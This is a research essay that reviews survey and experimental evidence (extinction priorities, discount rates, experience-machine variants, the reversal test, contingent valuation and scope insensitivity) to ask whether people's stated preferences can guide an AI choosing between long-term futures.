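Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2020), in *How much do we value future generations*, found a similar gap in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China. Most people said they cared about future generations, and many would accept a somewhat lower standard of living to help them, yet many opposed specific policies that would do so. Some opposition could come from doubt that the policies would work, or distrust of institutions, rather than a lack of concern.

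Such explanations do not account for a contradiction within Coleman and colleagues' first group. The same 185 people estimated how likely extinction was in the next 100 years, and said how likely it would have to be for prevention to be the very highest priority. The median answers were 5% and 30%. For 71% of participants, the required likelihood was higher than their own estimate, which implies that prevention should not be the highest priority. Since 63% agreed that it should be, at least 34% must have contradicted themselves. Asking people whether they agree with a statement and asking them to name a threshold are two ways of measuring the same judgment, so this is a failure of procedure invariance.

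Next, the researchers tried to change people's thresholds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely a risk of killing everyone in a city of a million people would have to be for reducing it to be the highest priority. This question was meant to counter scope insensitivity, in which answers barely change when the amount at stake changes greatly. The median threshold for extinction was 9.5% in this group and 20% in the other. All participants then said how they would divide limited resources between extinction risks and each of five other issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risks). The average was 0.64 with the city question and 0.54 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

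In a second experiment, some of the 568 participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson in calculating expected value. The lesson did not change their priorities either, which averaged −0.69 with the lesson and −0.68 without it. It lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed and do not follow from the probabilities they state. If so, an AI that inferred someone's priorities from their stated probabilities and thresholds would get those priorities wrong. People seem to have made up the thresholds to satisfy the question, and nothing else in their answers seems to depend on those numbers.

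But the priorities may not be so fixed either. People who received no intervention averaged 0.54 in the first experiment, slightly favouring work on extinction, and −0.68 in the second, slightly favouring the other issues. The surveys took place two months apart and used the same scale and five issues. The gap is about 12 times the effect of the city question. In the first experiment, participants had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened. In the second, they had just estimated how likely extinction was. People may give an event higher priority after thinking about how bad it would be, and lower priority after thinking about how unlikely it is. Coleman and colleagues did not design the surveys to test this, and the samples may have differed in other ways.

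### A life today and a life in a century

Plans that last for centuries also require a judgment about how much future lives count compared with present ones. Economists express this as a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a benefit loses value as it moves into the future. If saving N lives in T years is as good as saving one today, the yearly rate r satisfies:

(1 + r)^T = N

For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed about 3,000 American households. In a typical question, respondents chose between a programme that would save 100 people from pollution now and one that would save 200 people in 25 years at the same cost. A follow-up question changed the terms to narrow down when each person would switch. For the median respondent, saving one life today was as good as saving six in 25 years or 45 in 100 years. These answers imply discount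 rates of about 7.4% and 3.9% a year.

Neither rate gives an AI a safe basis for a 300-year plan. At 3.9%, saving one person today is worth as much as saving about 91,000 people in 300 years, and at 7.4%, 2.2 billion. Cropper and colleagues found that the implied rate was 17% a year over five years and kept falling as the horizon grew, so their respondents did not apply a single rate.

It is also unclear whether the answers measure how much people value future lives. In one of the surveys, 31% of those who always chose to save lives today explained that technological progress would provide other ways to save people in the future, and 15% said that the future was uncertain. Someone who gives the first reason may value future lives as much as present ones but doubt that the people in the question would die. Cropper and colleagues acknowledged that such respondents may not have answered the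 intended question.

Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, gave 401 respondents several versions of the question to test how much these results depended on it. The implied discount rates varied widely, and in many formats respondents showed no preference for present generations over future ones. Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure time preferences*, list seven formats in his study. Two of the most common are choice, as in the pollution question, and matching, in which people fill in a missing number, as in the road safety study. Matching produced lower discount rates than choice. Frederick suspected that asking people to choose between fewer lives now and more lives later suggests to them that they ought to discount future lives, "otherwise, why would the experimenter be asking the question".

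The largest reversal came when he asked about generations instead of years. Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017), in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, report that he offered two programmes that would each save 300 lives. One would save all 300 in the respondent's own generation. The other would save 100 in that generation, 100 in their children's and 100 in their grandchildren's. Respondents chose the equal division 80% of the time.

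Cropper and colleagues' median respondent would have chosen very differently, because she counted one life today as equal to six in 25 years or 11 in 50 years. If generations are 25 years apart, she would value the equal division at 100 + 100/6 + 100/11, or about 126 present lives, and the programme that helps only her own generation at 300.

However, the 80% does not show that people value lives equally across generations. Someone who did would have no reason to prefer either programme, since both save 300 people. Those who chose the equal division seem to like even shares, a preference that can appear even when no later generation is involved. Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020), in *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*, asked 101 students to rate different ways of saving the same number of lives over three years, such as 24 in one year or eight in each. They also found a preference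 for spreading the lives saved across the years.

Graham and colleagues worried about the appeal of equal shares in their own survey of nearly 10,000 British adults. They offered three policies, each of which would save six million lives across three generations:

- Policy A would save three million in the respondent's generation, two million in their children's and one million in their grandchildren's.
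- Policy B would save none in the respondent's generation and three million in each of the next two.
- Policy C would save two million in each generation.

Only 13% chose policy A, while 26% chose B and 54% chose C. The researchers then changed C so that it would save one million, two million and three million. C's share fell only slightly, to 51%, while A's rose to 23%.

If people had chosen C only because it was equal, they would have had no reason to prefer the new C to A, its mirror image. They may have wanted to favour their grandchildren, or they may have liked a compromise, since both versions of C gave their own generation less than A and more than B. The survey cannot separate these explanations. Choices also depended on what the policies did. When they prevented floods instead of saving lives, 29% to 32% of people chose the one that most helped their own generation.

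Most of these differences come from emphasis. "25 years from now" may make people think of progress and uncertainty, while "your grandchildren's generation" may make them think of family and fairness. All of these are relevant, and a person could reasonably want to weigh them together. Other differences come only from the procedure, with no new fact or consideration to explain them. *Time Discounting* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) describes a study that asked how much money in 30 years would be as good as $100 today. The median answer was $10,000, which implies a discount rate of about 17% a year. When people were asked how much money today would be as good as $100 in 30 years, the median answer was $50, which implies a rate of about 2% a year.

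A review of earlier studies found implied yearly discount rates ranging from −6% to infinity, with no sign that the estimates were converging over time. The reviewers suspected that many of the rates would be low or even zero if researchers removed the influence of uncertainty, inflation and other confounding factors. Estimates still vary. According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a 2022 meta-analysis put the average rate at about 0.33 a year but stressed how uncertain the estimates were and how much they depended on context.

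The best way to ask about a preference depends on what the answer is for. Hardisty and colleagues compared methods of measuring preferences about money in a study of 516 people and then in a second study. Matching gave people fewer hints about the expected answer, but choice questions better predicted real behaviour, such as smoking and paying off credit card debt. Answers about saving lives in 100 years cannot be checked this way, because there is no later behaviour to compare them with.

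How people weigh inequality also depends on the question. Venmans and Groom (2021) asked people to assess projects that would improve air, forests or soil for groups whose surroundings differed in quality. Their measure of aversion to inequality averaged 2.9 when the groups lived in different places at the same time, 2.0 when they lived at different times and the environment was getting worse, and 1.4 when it was improving. At 2.9, a small improvement counts about 7.5 times as much for people whose environment is half as good. At 1.4, it counts about 2.6 times as much. People might reasonably care more about inequality between people living at the same time than between people living at different times, but a planner who measured aversion to one kind of inequality and applied it to the other would get the wrong weights.

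### What stayed the same

Some judgments changed little across all these versions. In every version that Schubert and colleagues showed to the British and American public, between 78% and 92% of people ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Most people in each survey also said that extinction would be bad, although the share depended a little on the answer options. When Schubert and colleagues offered only "bad" and "not bad", 78% chose "bad". When Coleman and colleagues also offered "good" and "neither good nor bad", between 66% and 70% chose "bad" in two American samples and one Chinese sample. Fewer than one in ten in each of these three samples said that extinction would be good.

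Answers to Cropper and colleagues' questions also followed a consistent pattern. More people chose the programme that saved lives today when it saved more lives relative to the alternative, and when the alternative's benefits lay further in the future. Different groups saw different numbers, so respondents could not have produced this pattern by keeping their own answers consistent. In Graham and colleagues' survey, no more than 32% of respondents chose the policy that most favoured their own generation in any version of either policy question.

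Consistency is harder to interpret when the same person answers every version. Guyse and colleagues report that Frederick and Loewenstein (2008) found different results from different formats when each person saw only one, but not when each person saw several. People who saw several may have noticed the conflict and settled on what they really thought, or they may have repeated their first answer, as Ariely and colleagues' participants seemed to do when they priced unpleasant noises.

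People therefore agree much more about which outcomes are better than about how much better they are. An AI can be fairly confident that most people want humanity to survive and want later generations to benefit from public policies too. That is enough to rule out a plan that risks extinction for a trivial gain. It does not help an AI choose between futures A and B, because humanity survives in both and the choice depends on how people weigh one good against another.

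## Are judgments about radically different ways of living any steadier?

To choose between futures A and B, people have to judge ways of living. The simulated surroundings of future B resemble the experience machine, a philosophical thought experiment in which a person has any experiences she likes while her body floats in a tank. Researchers have asked students, philosophers and members of the public whether such a life is worth choosing. The share who preferred the machine has ranged from 10% to 87%, depending on the version of the thought experiment.

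### Nozick's question

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You would choose your experiences two years at a time, and while plugged in you would believe that everything was really happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay out. Nozick asked whether you would plug in.

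Nozick meant the question as a challenge to hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. A hedonist should accept the offer. Nozick expected most readers to refuse, and gave three reasons. People want to do things, not just experience doing them, they want to be a certain sort of person, and they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. In 1989 he also considered a machine that gave everyone the same illusion, which is closer to future B if the people in B share their surroundings. He found it less objectionable, but still objectionable.

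Most people refuse the original offer. Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, asked 79 first-year students the 1974 question for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), and 84% chose reality.

### Already inside the machine

Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's experience machine question. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retold it, a man comes to your door and tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and that you can now unplug. People who refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality should want to unplug, while those who refuse because they want to keep the life they know should stay.

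When people were asked to imagine that they were already in an experience machine, the share who would stay varied with what they were told about their real life. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that 87% would stay if they were really in a maximum security prison, and 50% would stay if they were really a millionaire in Monaco. In another version, De Brigard told participants only that their real life was nothing like the one they had known, and 59% stayed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 13% chose reality, but this figure comes from the prison version, which gave people an obvious reason to stay.

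The Monaco version is better evidence that people prefer what they have. It offered a life that was both real and pleasant, and half the participants still turned it down. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, which means favouring an option because it is the current one. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) defends this explanation again, along with aversion to risk. However, each version had only 24 participants, all students. Basil Smith (2011) asked a similar question of a more varied group in two countries, and 71% chose to stay in the machine. Smith thought their choice was rational rather than biased, because leaving would mean losing their friends and their home.

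### Choosing for a stranger

In De Brigard's question, the machine is the status quo, so any status quo bias favours it. Weijers tried to write a version in which neither option had this advantage. A stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now pick one for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. Of 82 students, about 55% said that the machine would be best for him, compared with 16% who would enter Nozick's machine themselves.

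Status quo bias explains only part of that difference. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) broke it into steps. Rewriting the question to remove distracting details raised the share choosing the machine by 16 points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12 points, and splitting the stranger's past between machine and reality added another 12. Only the last step removed the status quo, although people may also be less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. An earlier round in 2011 also found a 12-point difference when the stranger's past was divided (60% against 48%).

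Rowland objected that the machine also offered Boris a far more enjoyable life. Someone could value reality and still think enough extra enjoyment would make up for losing it. Rowland therefore told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy either way, and that both options would be new lives for him. This time 73 chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But participants explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

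These two results are compatible. Most people seem to give reality some weight, and about half would give it up on Boris's behalf for a much more enjoyable life. *Experience machines, conflicting intuitions and the bipartite characterization of well-being* (2018) offers a similar explanation, that people calculate trade-offs and so answer differently when the terms change. Rowland's result cannot show how much weight reality gets, because Boris gave up nothing by having the real life. Weijers and Nicholls named this difficulty in *Freebie Problem* (2018). Anyone who suspects that reality might matter even slightly should choose it when they would lose nothing by doing so.

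If an AI asks people about future B without saying how enjoyable life there would be, each respondent has to make their own assumption. The AI would also need to know how much enjoyment makes up for the loss of reality, and these experiments show only that some finite amount is enough for many people.

Other differences are harder to reconcile. Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29% of participants would accept the machine in a short version of Nozick's thought experiment, but 53% would accept a pill that provided pleasant experiences. The pill is partly a different offer, because it leaves people in touch with the world around them, but it is also more familiar than a tank and electrodes.

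Some people also answer a different question from the one they were asked. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study gave reasons that the question had ruled out, such as that the machine might break down. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr tested whether philosophers do better, and found such errors in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did. Some participants refused the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it. These results fit Dai's suggestion that people judge their own picture of an alien situation, and training in philosophy does not seem to correct that picture.

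### The reversal test

Status quo bias is common outside philosophy. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the first group's.

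It is harder to tell whether someone's moral judgment about the future is biased in this way, and Bostrom and Ord proposed a test. It applies to anything that can vary by degrees, such as average intelligence. If a woman thinks that raising everyone's intelligence would make the world worse, the test is to ask her whether lowering it would make the world better. If she says that this would be worse too, she must believe that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make the world worse. Few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if humanity were at one. Unless she can explain why it is, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

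Some people can explain why they oppose a change in either direction. For example, making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, vehicles and buildings suit people of present heights. Someone who opposes both an increase and a decrease in height for these reasons has passed the test.

Bostrom and Ord added a second test for people who reply that any change would be costly or risky. Their main example is a poison that lowers intelligence, but they also apply the test to healthy lifespans, which matter more for future B. Suppose a pollutant is about to shorten everyone's healthy life by ten years. A permanent treatment would slow ageing by just enough to cancel the loss, and most people would presumably want it. Many years later the pollutant starts to disappear, so people will now live ten years longer than they did before the pollution. The question is then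 whether they should take up heavy smoking to bring lifespans back down.

In the double reversal test, a spreading pollutant would shorten people's lives, so they must take a treatment to keep their present lifespan. When the pollutant disappears, the treatment will make them live longer unless they do something to prevent it, such as smoking. The test separates two meanings of "the status quo": the present lifespan and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. Someone who wants the treatment but refuses to smoke can't be defending the present lifespan as such. If smoking to avoid a longer life seems absurd to them, they must think the longer lives are better, all things considered, which is a strong reason to think the treatment would have been good even without the pollutant.

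### Testing a preference for future A

Future A is close to the present, so a preference for it could be status quo bias. Future B differs in population, ageing and surroundings, and the test applies to each separately.

Ageing is the clearest case. Someone who thinks people should go on ageing as they do now can be asked whether people should age faster. Bostrom and Ord point out that the US President's Council on Bioethics once came close to asking itself this question. In its report, the council worried that much longer lives might be worth less, but said it did not want shorter ones and did not consider the present lifespan ideal. Bostrom and Ord replied that if the council thought both longer and shorter maximum lifespans would be worse, it needed to argue for the present one.

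But Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that the test is less informative about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. For example, a respondent who thinks the best lifespan is 150 years would welcome a small step towards future B but still prefer A to a world where nobody ages. The test would then show that she wants a third future, which the AI did not offer.

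The test may find no bias in judgments about simulated surroundings. People already spend some time in video games and virtual reality, so a man who dislikes future B because its people live in simulations may also think that people today should spend less time in them. His view is consistent and does not favour the present. Bostrom and Ord make the same allowance for the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement and also seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children.

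The separate answers also don't add up to a verdict on future B. Someone might welcome longer lives and accept simulated surroundings, but dread an endless life in a simulation. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they overlooked a way to justify preferring the status quo.

### Good reasons to keep what exists

People may prefer the present because changing it would be difficult. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, which might reasonably keep its old units of measurement because switching to the better metric system would be so expensive. They reply that people bear the burden of switching only once, while the benefits of an improvement are permanent. This is a powerful reply over 300 years, but it leaves out that the generations living through the change to future B would bear the burden,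 and most of the benefits would go to people born later.

Attachment is harder to deal with. In a well-known experiment, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which would not be irrational. They set such feelings aside because they want to know how to make sound ethical judgments, not just what people like. An AI that asks people about their preferences cannot ignore these feelings so easily, since what people like is part of what it is trying to learn.

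Weijers tested how much attachment to particular people affects choices about the machine. He offered 140 American adults a permanent place in a machine that would give them a much more enjoyable life, including time with simulated versions of their favourite people, and 42% thought it best to accept. He told another 101 that their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would have no further contact with them. In that group, 68% thought it best to accept. Some of the apparent preference for reality is therefore attachment to particular people. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) leaves open whether this is a bias or a reasonable wish to keep one's relationships.

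An AI planning for the next few decades should give such attachments heavy weight, but they count for less in a judgment about people living in 300 years, who will have friends and homes of their own.

### Polls about pausing AI

Changes of wording have had little effect on some polls about AI, which also ask people to compare the present with something unfamiliar. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked three groups of Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% when the question gave no arguments, 61% with an argument for the pause and 60% with arguments on both sides. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, GovAI, a research organisation, asked whether "AI", "robots" or both needed careful management. The choice of term did not change the answers.

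Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 US adults on pausing work on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". About 67% were in favour, 16% opposed and 17% not sure. The question attributed the idea to "some experts", which may have raised support. Support was higher than in 2023, which could also reflect the two years between the polls or the different proposal.

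The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that two-thirds of US adults thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Because the question specified a lack of proper safeguards, people could agree and still want superhuman AI that had them.

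YouGov's steady totals do not show that individuals had steady opinions. Each person saw only one wording, so the arguments could have moved some people towards a pause and others away from it. The YouGov wordings also all described the same proposal, whereas the other studies changed Boris's life or, in the extinction surveys, the catastrophe.

A pause keeps AI roughly as it is, so status quo bias could raise support for one however the question is worded. The reversal test, which would ask supporters whether AI should be less capable than it is today, is little help here. Many may say no, not necessarily because they think today's level is best, but because they want regulation to come before AI becomes more capable. That preference is about the order of events, so it has no opposite direction to test.

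### The strange world or the move into it

A respondent who rejects future B may think it would be a bad place to live, or she may not want to go through the change. An AI would need to distinguish between these objections. A slower or gentler route would not help if she objects to the world itself, but if she objects to the move, she might accept B for distant descendants who got there gradually and by choice.

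The experience machine experiments suggest that people object both to living in a simulation and to changing lives. Rowland made both of Boris's options new lives, and nearly everyone still preferred reality, which suggests that they object to the simulated life itself. Weijers's 12 points for a divided past suggest that people also mind the move. The experiment with the absent family is harder to interpret because it also made reality lonelier. It shows that people care about company, but it cannot show how much they mind the move.

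But none of these experiments describes most of the people in future B. Boris and everyone who imagined a machine for themselves had spent at least part of their lives in reality. Most of the trillion people in future B would be born in simulated surroundings, might know that they were simulated, and would have no earlier life to lose.

A better experiment would describe two distant societies, one that has always been like A and one that has always been like B. One group of participants would say which society is better. A second group would say whether the society like A should become like B, and a third would judge the reverse change. If participants preferred the society like A only when judging a change, they would be objecting to the change. If all three groups preferred it, they would probably be objecting to the simulated life itself, though they might favour the society like A because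 their own world is much like it.

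## Do answers track how much is at stake?

Suppose future B would have a hundred times as many people as future A. An AI choosing between them needs to know how much this difference matters. It can learn this from people's answers only if those answers change by a sensible amount when the number of people changes. Economists have tested whether answers change this way in surveys about lakes, forests and wildlife. They often found scope insensitivity, meaning that answers changed too little with the amount at stake. Coleman and colleagues tried to counter this pattern with their question about a city.

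Most of these tests use contingent valuation, a survey method that asks what people would pay for something that has no market price, such as a clean lake or the survival of a rare bird. Governments use the results to weigh the costs and benefits of policies and to estimate the damage from oil spills. Early surveys asked people to name an amount. Researchers now usually describe a policy, state what it would cost, and ask people to vote for or against it. They show different groups different costs and estimate the average value from the share of each group that votes in favour.

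### Birds in oil ponds

In the best-known test, William Desvousges and colleagues (1992) asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died this way each year, a second read 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, as Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade report in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (1999). A few very large answers can distort an average, but the median was also the same in all three groups, at $25, according to Carson's *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997).

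A simple formula shows how weak the response was. Suppose the stated value V depends on the number of birds N as follows:

V = k × N^b

Here k is a constant and b measures how strongly the value responds to the number of birds. Doubling the number doubles the value if b is 1 and makes no difference if b is 0. A hundredfold increase in birds raised the average from $80 to $88, so b = ln(88/80) / ln(100), or about 0.02. On the same curve, 200 billion birds, a million times the largest number in the survey, would be worth about $117.

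If answers about human lives followed this curve, a trillion lives would count only 15% more than a billion, and future B would count 10% more than future A because of its size. The value of b matters more when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose that A is certain, that an attempt to reach B might fail and leave nothing of value, and that lives in the two futures are equally good. With b at 0.02, the AI should attempt B only if it is at least 91% likely to succeed. With b at 1, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. Many people would call the second policy reckless, so a weak response to numbers is not necessarily a mistake.

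The bird study had weaknesses. Respondents filled in the questionnaire on their own in Atlanta shopping malls, and the questionnaire described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so someone who went by the percentages saw three small and similar harms. Schkade and Payne later gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered, with an interviewer in the room. The median answers were $25, $30 and $50. The averages were erratic ($84, $62 and $122), but Carson found that they rose steadily once he dropped the two largest answers. Even so, the median only doubled when the number of birds rose a hundredfold, and Carson concedes that the original study probably supports the critics.

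### What a dollar answer expresses

Kahneman and colleagues argue that people answer such questions by expressing an attitude, a weak or strong feeling for or against something. A smile, a rating and a sum of money can all express the same feeling. Someone who reads about the oil ponds probably pictures one exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and the strength of their feeling about that picture determines how much they say they would pay. The picture is much the same whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds die. Similarly, people who look back on a painful medical procedure judge it largely by a typical moment and give little weight to how long it lasted.

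If this is right, people should rank public problems in much the same order however they express their feelings. Kahneman and Ritov tested this with 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum, who judged 37 problems, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. Each visitor either said how much they would pay or rated the problems for importance, for political support or for the satisfaction of contributing. The four rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87.

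The payments were much noisier than the ratings. Differences between the problems explained only 4% of the variation in payments, compared with 8% to 16% in ratings. Kahneman and colleagues compare naming a payment to judging the loudness of sounds without an agreed unit. One listener may call a tone 10 and another 500, though both hear it the same way and agree that a second tone is twice as loud. When the researchers converted each visitor's answers into ranks, the problems explained 23% of the variation in payments and 26% to 28% in ratings. The payments therefore carried nearly as much information as the ratings about which problems mattered more, but they were a poor measure of any problem's worth in dollars.

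People do respond to quantity when a question makes it prominent and easy to judge, such as by showing several quantities side by side. But they seem to add quantity to their valuation when they should multiply by it. In another study, Kahneman and Ritov told people that the population of a species in a coastal reserve had fallen by a certain percentage, and varied both the species and the percentage. A larger fall raised concern by about the same amount for popular and unpopular species, although each lost animal should matter more if the species matters more. Someone who thought about future B in this way would treat its trillion people as a separate advantage, added to the end of ageing.

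Kahneman and colleagues conclude that better instructions will not solve the problem, because it comes from the way people judge things in general.

### What better surveys find

Economists who use contingent valuation argue that answers do track how much is at stake. Carson lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different versions of a good, such as a smaller and a larger programme, and their answers differed significantly in the expected direction. In 19 of these studies, people valued the good largely for its existence, as they do spotted owls. Critics had expected answers to vary least for such goods. Carson blames failures to find a difference on small samples, poor descriptions, and surveys by telephone or in shopping malls, where people pay less attention.

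Some apparent failures may be sensible answers. In one survey, people valued a plan to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms below a plan to preserve 75% of them, probably because they did not believe the larger plan would work. In another, Californians valued two successive rises in the level of Mono Lake highly but a third much less. The third would have toppled many of the lake's famous rock towers. A respondent who gives no extra weight to the trillion people in future B may likewise doubt that anyone could bring it about, or think that so many people would spoil it.

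Kahneman and colleagues dispute some of the evidence that answers track how much is at stake. In a study that Carson led, people were willing to pay more to help two kinds of bird and two kinds of fish than to help the fish alone. But the birds were bald eagles and peregrine falcons, and the fish were obscure, so people may have been willing to pay more for the eagles and ignored the number of species.

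*Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) collects 13 explanations for why answers change little with the amount at stake, and several involve no mistake by the respondent. One is that each additional unit of a good can be worth less than the last. In a study of giant pandas, people would pay $0.72 a hectare for the first five hectares of protected land, but almost nothing for a further hectare once there were 200. Budgets also limit answers, because people have already committed much of their income to fixed expenses. Others concern the survey itself, including whether respondents think anyone will act on it.

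This last concern is a main reason researchers ask people to vote. If respondents believe that their votes could decide a policy, and that everyone would have to pay the stated cost, it is in their interest to vote for it only if it is worth that cost to them. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, describe a consensus that a single yes-or-no question of this kind is the "gold standard".

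Lopes and Kipperberg tested several explanations for why answers may not track the stakes, using a survey about preventing oil spills in Arctic Norway. People would pay 1,086 kroner to prevent a small spill and 1,869 kroner to prevent a very large one. The survey covered four sizes of spill, and only the difference between these two was statistically significant. The effect of spill size became clearer when the researchers allowed for people's doubts about whether the plan would work and excluded some respondents based on their answers to follow-up questions. They made these adjustments after collecting the data, and another team might have chosen different ones.

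These explanations help less with futures A and B. Budgets do prevent dollar answers from rising in proportion to the stakes. Saving 200 billion birds at the first group's four cents a bird would cost each respondent $8 billion. But a budget cannot explain why people offered no more for 20,000 birds than for 2,000. Diminishing value makes sense for lakes, because a family that can swim in one gains little from a hundredth. Whether the hundredth billion lives matter less than the first billion is a moral question, and a flat dollar answer does not show that respondents considered it. A vote with real consequences gives people a reason to answer sincerely, but they can still base a sincere answer on a mental picture of one typical person.

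### How much sensitivity is enough?

Even the successful studies mostly show only that people would pay more for a larger benefit, and an AI would need to know how much more. In 1993 a panel of experts advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration on contingent valuation said they would judge a survey unreliable if it showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult", meaning the size of the damage. A year later they clarified that they meant an implausibly weak response.

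Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, pointed out that a statistically significant difference can still be far too small. They favoured an adding-up test, which checks whether the amount people would pay for two things together equals what they would pay for the first plus what they would pay for the second once they had bought the first. They found only three studies that let them judge the size of the response, and they judged the response inadequate in all three. One of these studies had passed the usual test of significance. Its researchers replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) that the critics had misread their scenarios and that these criteria could not be applied to their study.

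Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, argued that the adding-up test is a flawed way to judge whether a response is large enough. He proposed using scope elasticity, the percentage change in what people would pay for each 1% change in the amount of the good. If the elasticity is constant, it equals b in the formula above. The table gives rough elasticities for surveys that Kahneman and colleagues or Carson describe. The last column shows how many times as much a trillion lives would count as ten billion if the same elasticity applied to lives.

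| What the survey varied | Increase in amount | Increase in payment | Elasticity | A trillion lives against ten billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, original study (means) | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| Birds, think-aloud study (medians) | 100 times | 2 times | 0.15 | 2 |
| Risk from chlorinated water | 600 times | 4 times | 0.22 | 2.7 |
| Road injuries prevented | 3 times | 1.29 times | 0.23 | 2.9 |
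| Area of wilderness protected | About 10 times | 2.8 times | 0.44 | 7.6 |

Economists disagree on how large the elasticity should be. Lopes and Kipperberg report that some accept any value clearly above zero, while others have suggested minimums of 0.2 or 0.5. At 0.2, a trillion lives would count 2.5 times as much as ten billion, and at 0.5, ten times as much. One theoretical analysis allows anything between 0 and 1, which would leave the AI to choose a multiple between 1 and 100.

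Both sides of this dispute had ties to lawsuits over oil spills. Exxon sponsored the bird study. In *They doth protest too much, methinks*, Whitehead (2024) writes that BP funded later criticism by Desvousges, Mathews and Train, and that he worked as a consultant for the State of Florida after BP's Deepwater Horizon spill. In the 2012 paper, just over a third of scope studies counted as passing. Whitehead objects that one of his papers passed only because a referee and an editor had rejected the extra analyses, some of which showed no significant effect, while another counted as mixed because it included such analyses. He also admits a statistical mistake in his criticism of a later study by Desvousges, Mathews and Train, but says that correcting it did not change his conclusions.

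The 2025 meta-analysis shows how much the result can depend on the statistical method. Whitehead and colleagues re-estimated values from 120 data sets of answers to yes-or-no questions. They ran 52 tests in which theory predicts the direction of a difference, such as a higher value for a larger reduction in health risk. They found a significant difference in 37% of the tests with one common way of estimating the average value, and in 73% with another. Only nine of the tests concerned the scope of a policy, and five of those showed no significant difference with the first method.

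Whitehead and colleagues caution against judging contingent valuation by these results. A yes-or-no answer shows only whether someone's value is above or below one price, and on average only about 70 people saw each price. In about a fifth of the comparisons between prices, support did not fall at the higher price, though it should have. An AI that could question millions of people could measure the response to scale precisely, but if that response came from people picturing one typical case, the precision would not make it a better guide.

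Jerry Hausman, a longstanding critic of contingent valuation, thinks that respondents "invent their answers on the fly", according to an OECD chapter on the method. The evidence supports people's rankings, and the direction in which their answers move in well-designed surveys, more than his view suggests. It gives little support to using the amounts people state to measure how much more a larger future is worth.

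### Billions of happy people

Some researchers have asked about the size of whole populations without mentioning money. In *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), 789 Americans compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size. Within each pair, everyone was equally happy, equally unhappy, or had a neutral life. The instructions ruled out overpopulation and shortages. Participants rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), with 4 for no preference.

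| Lives in both civilisations | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

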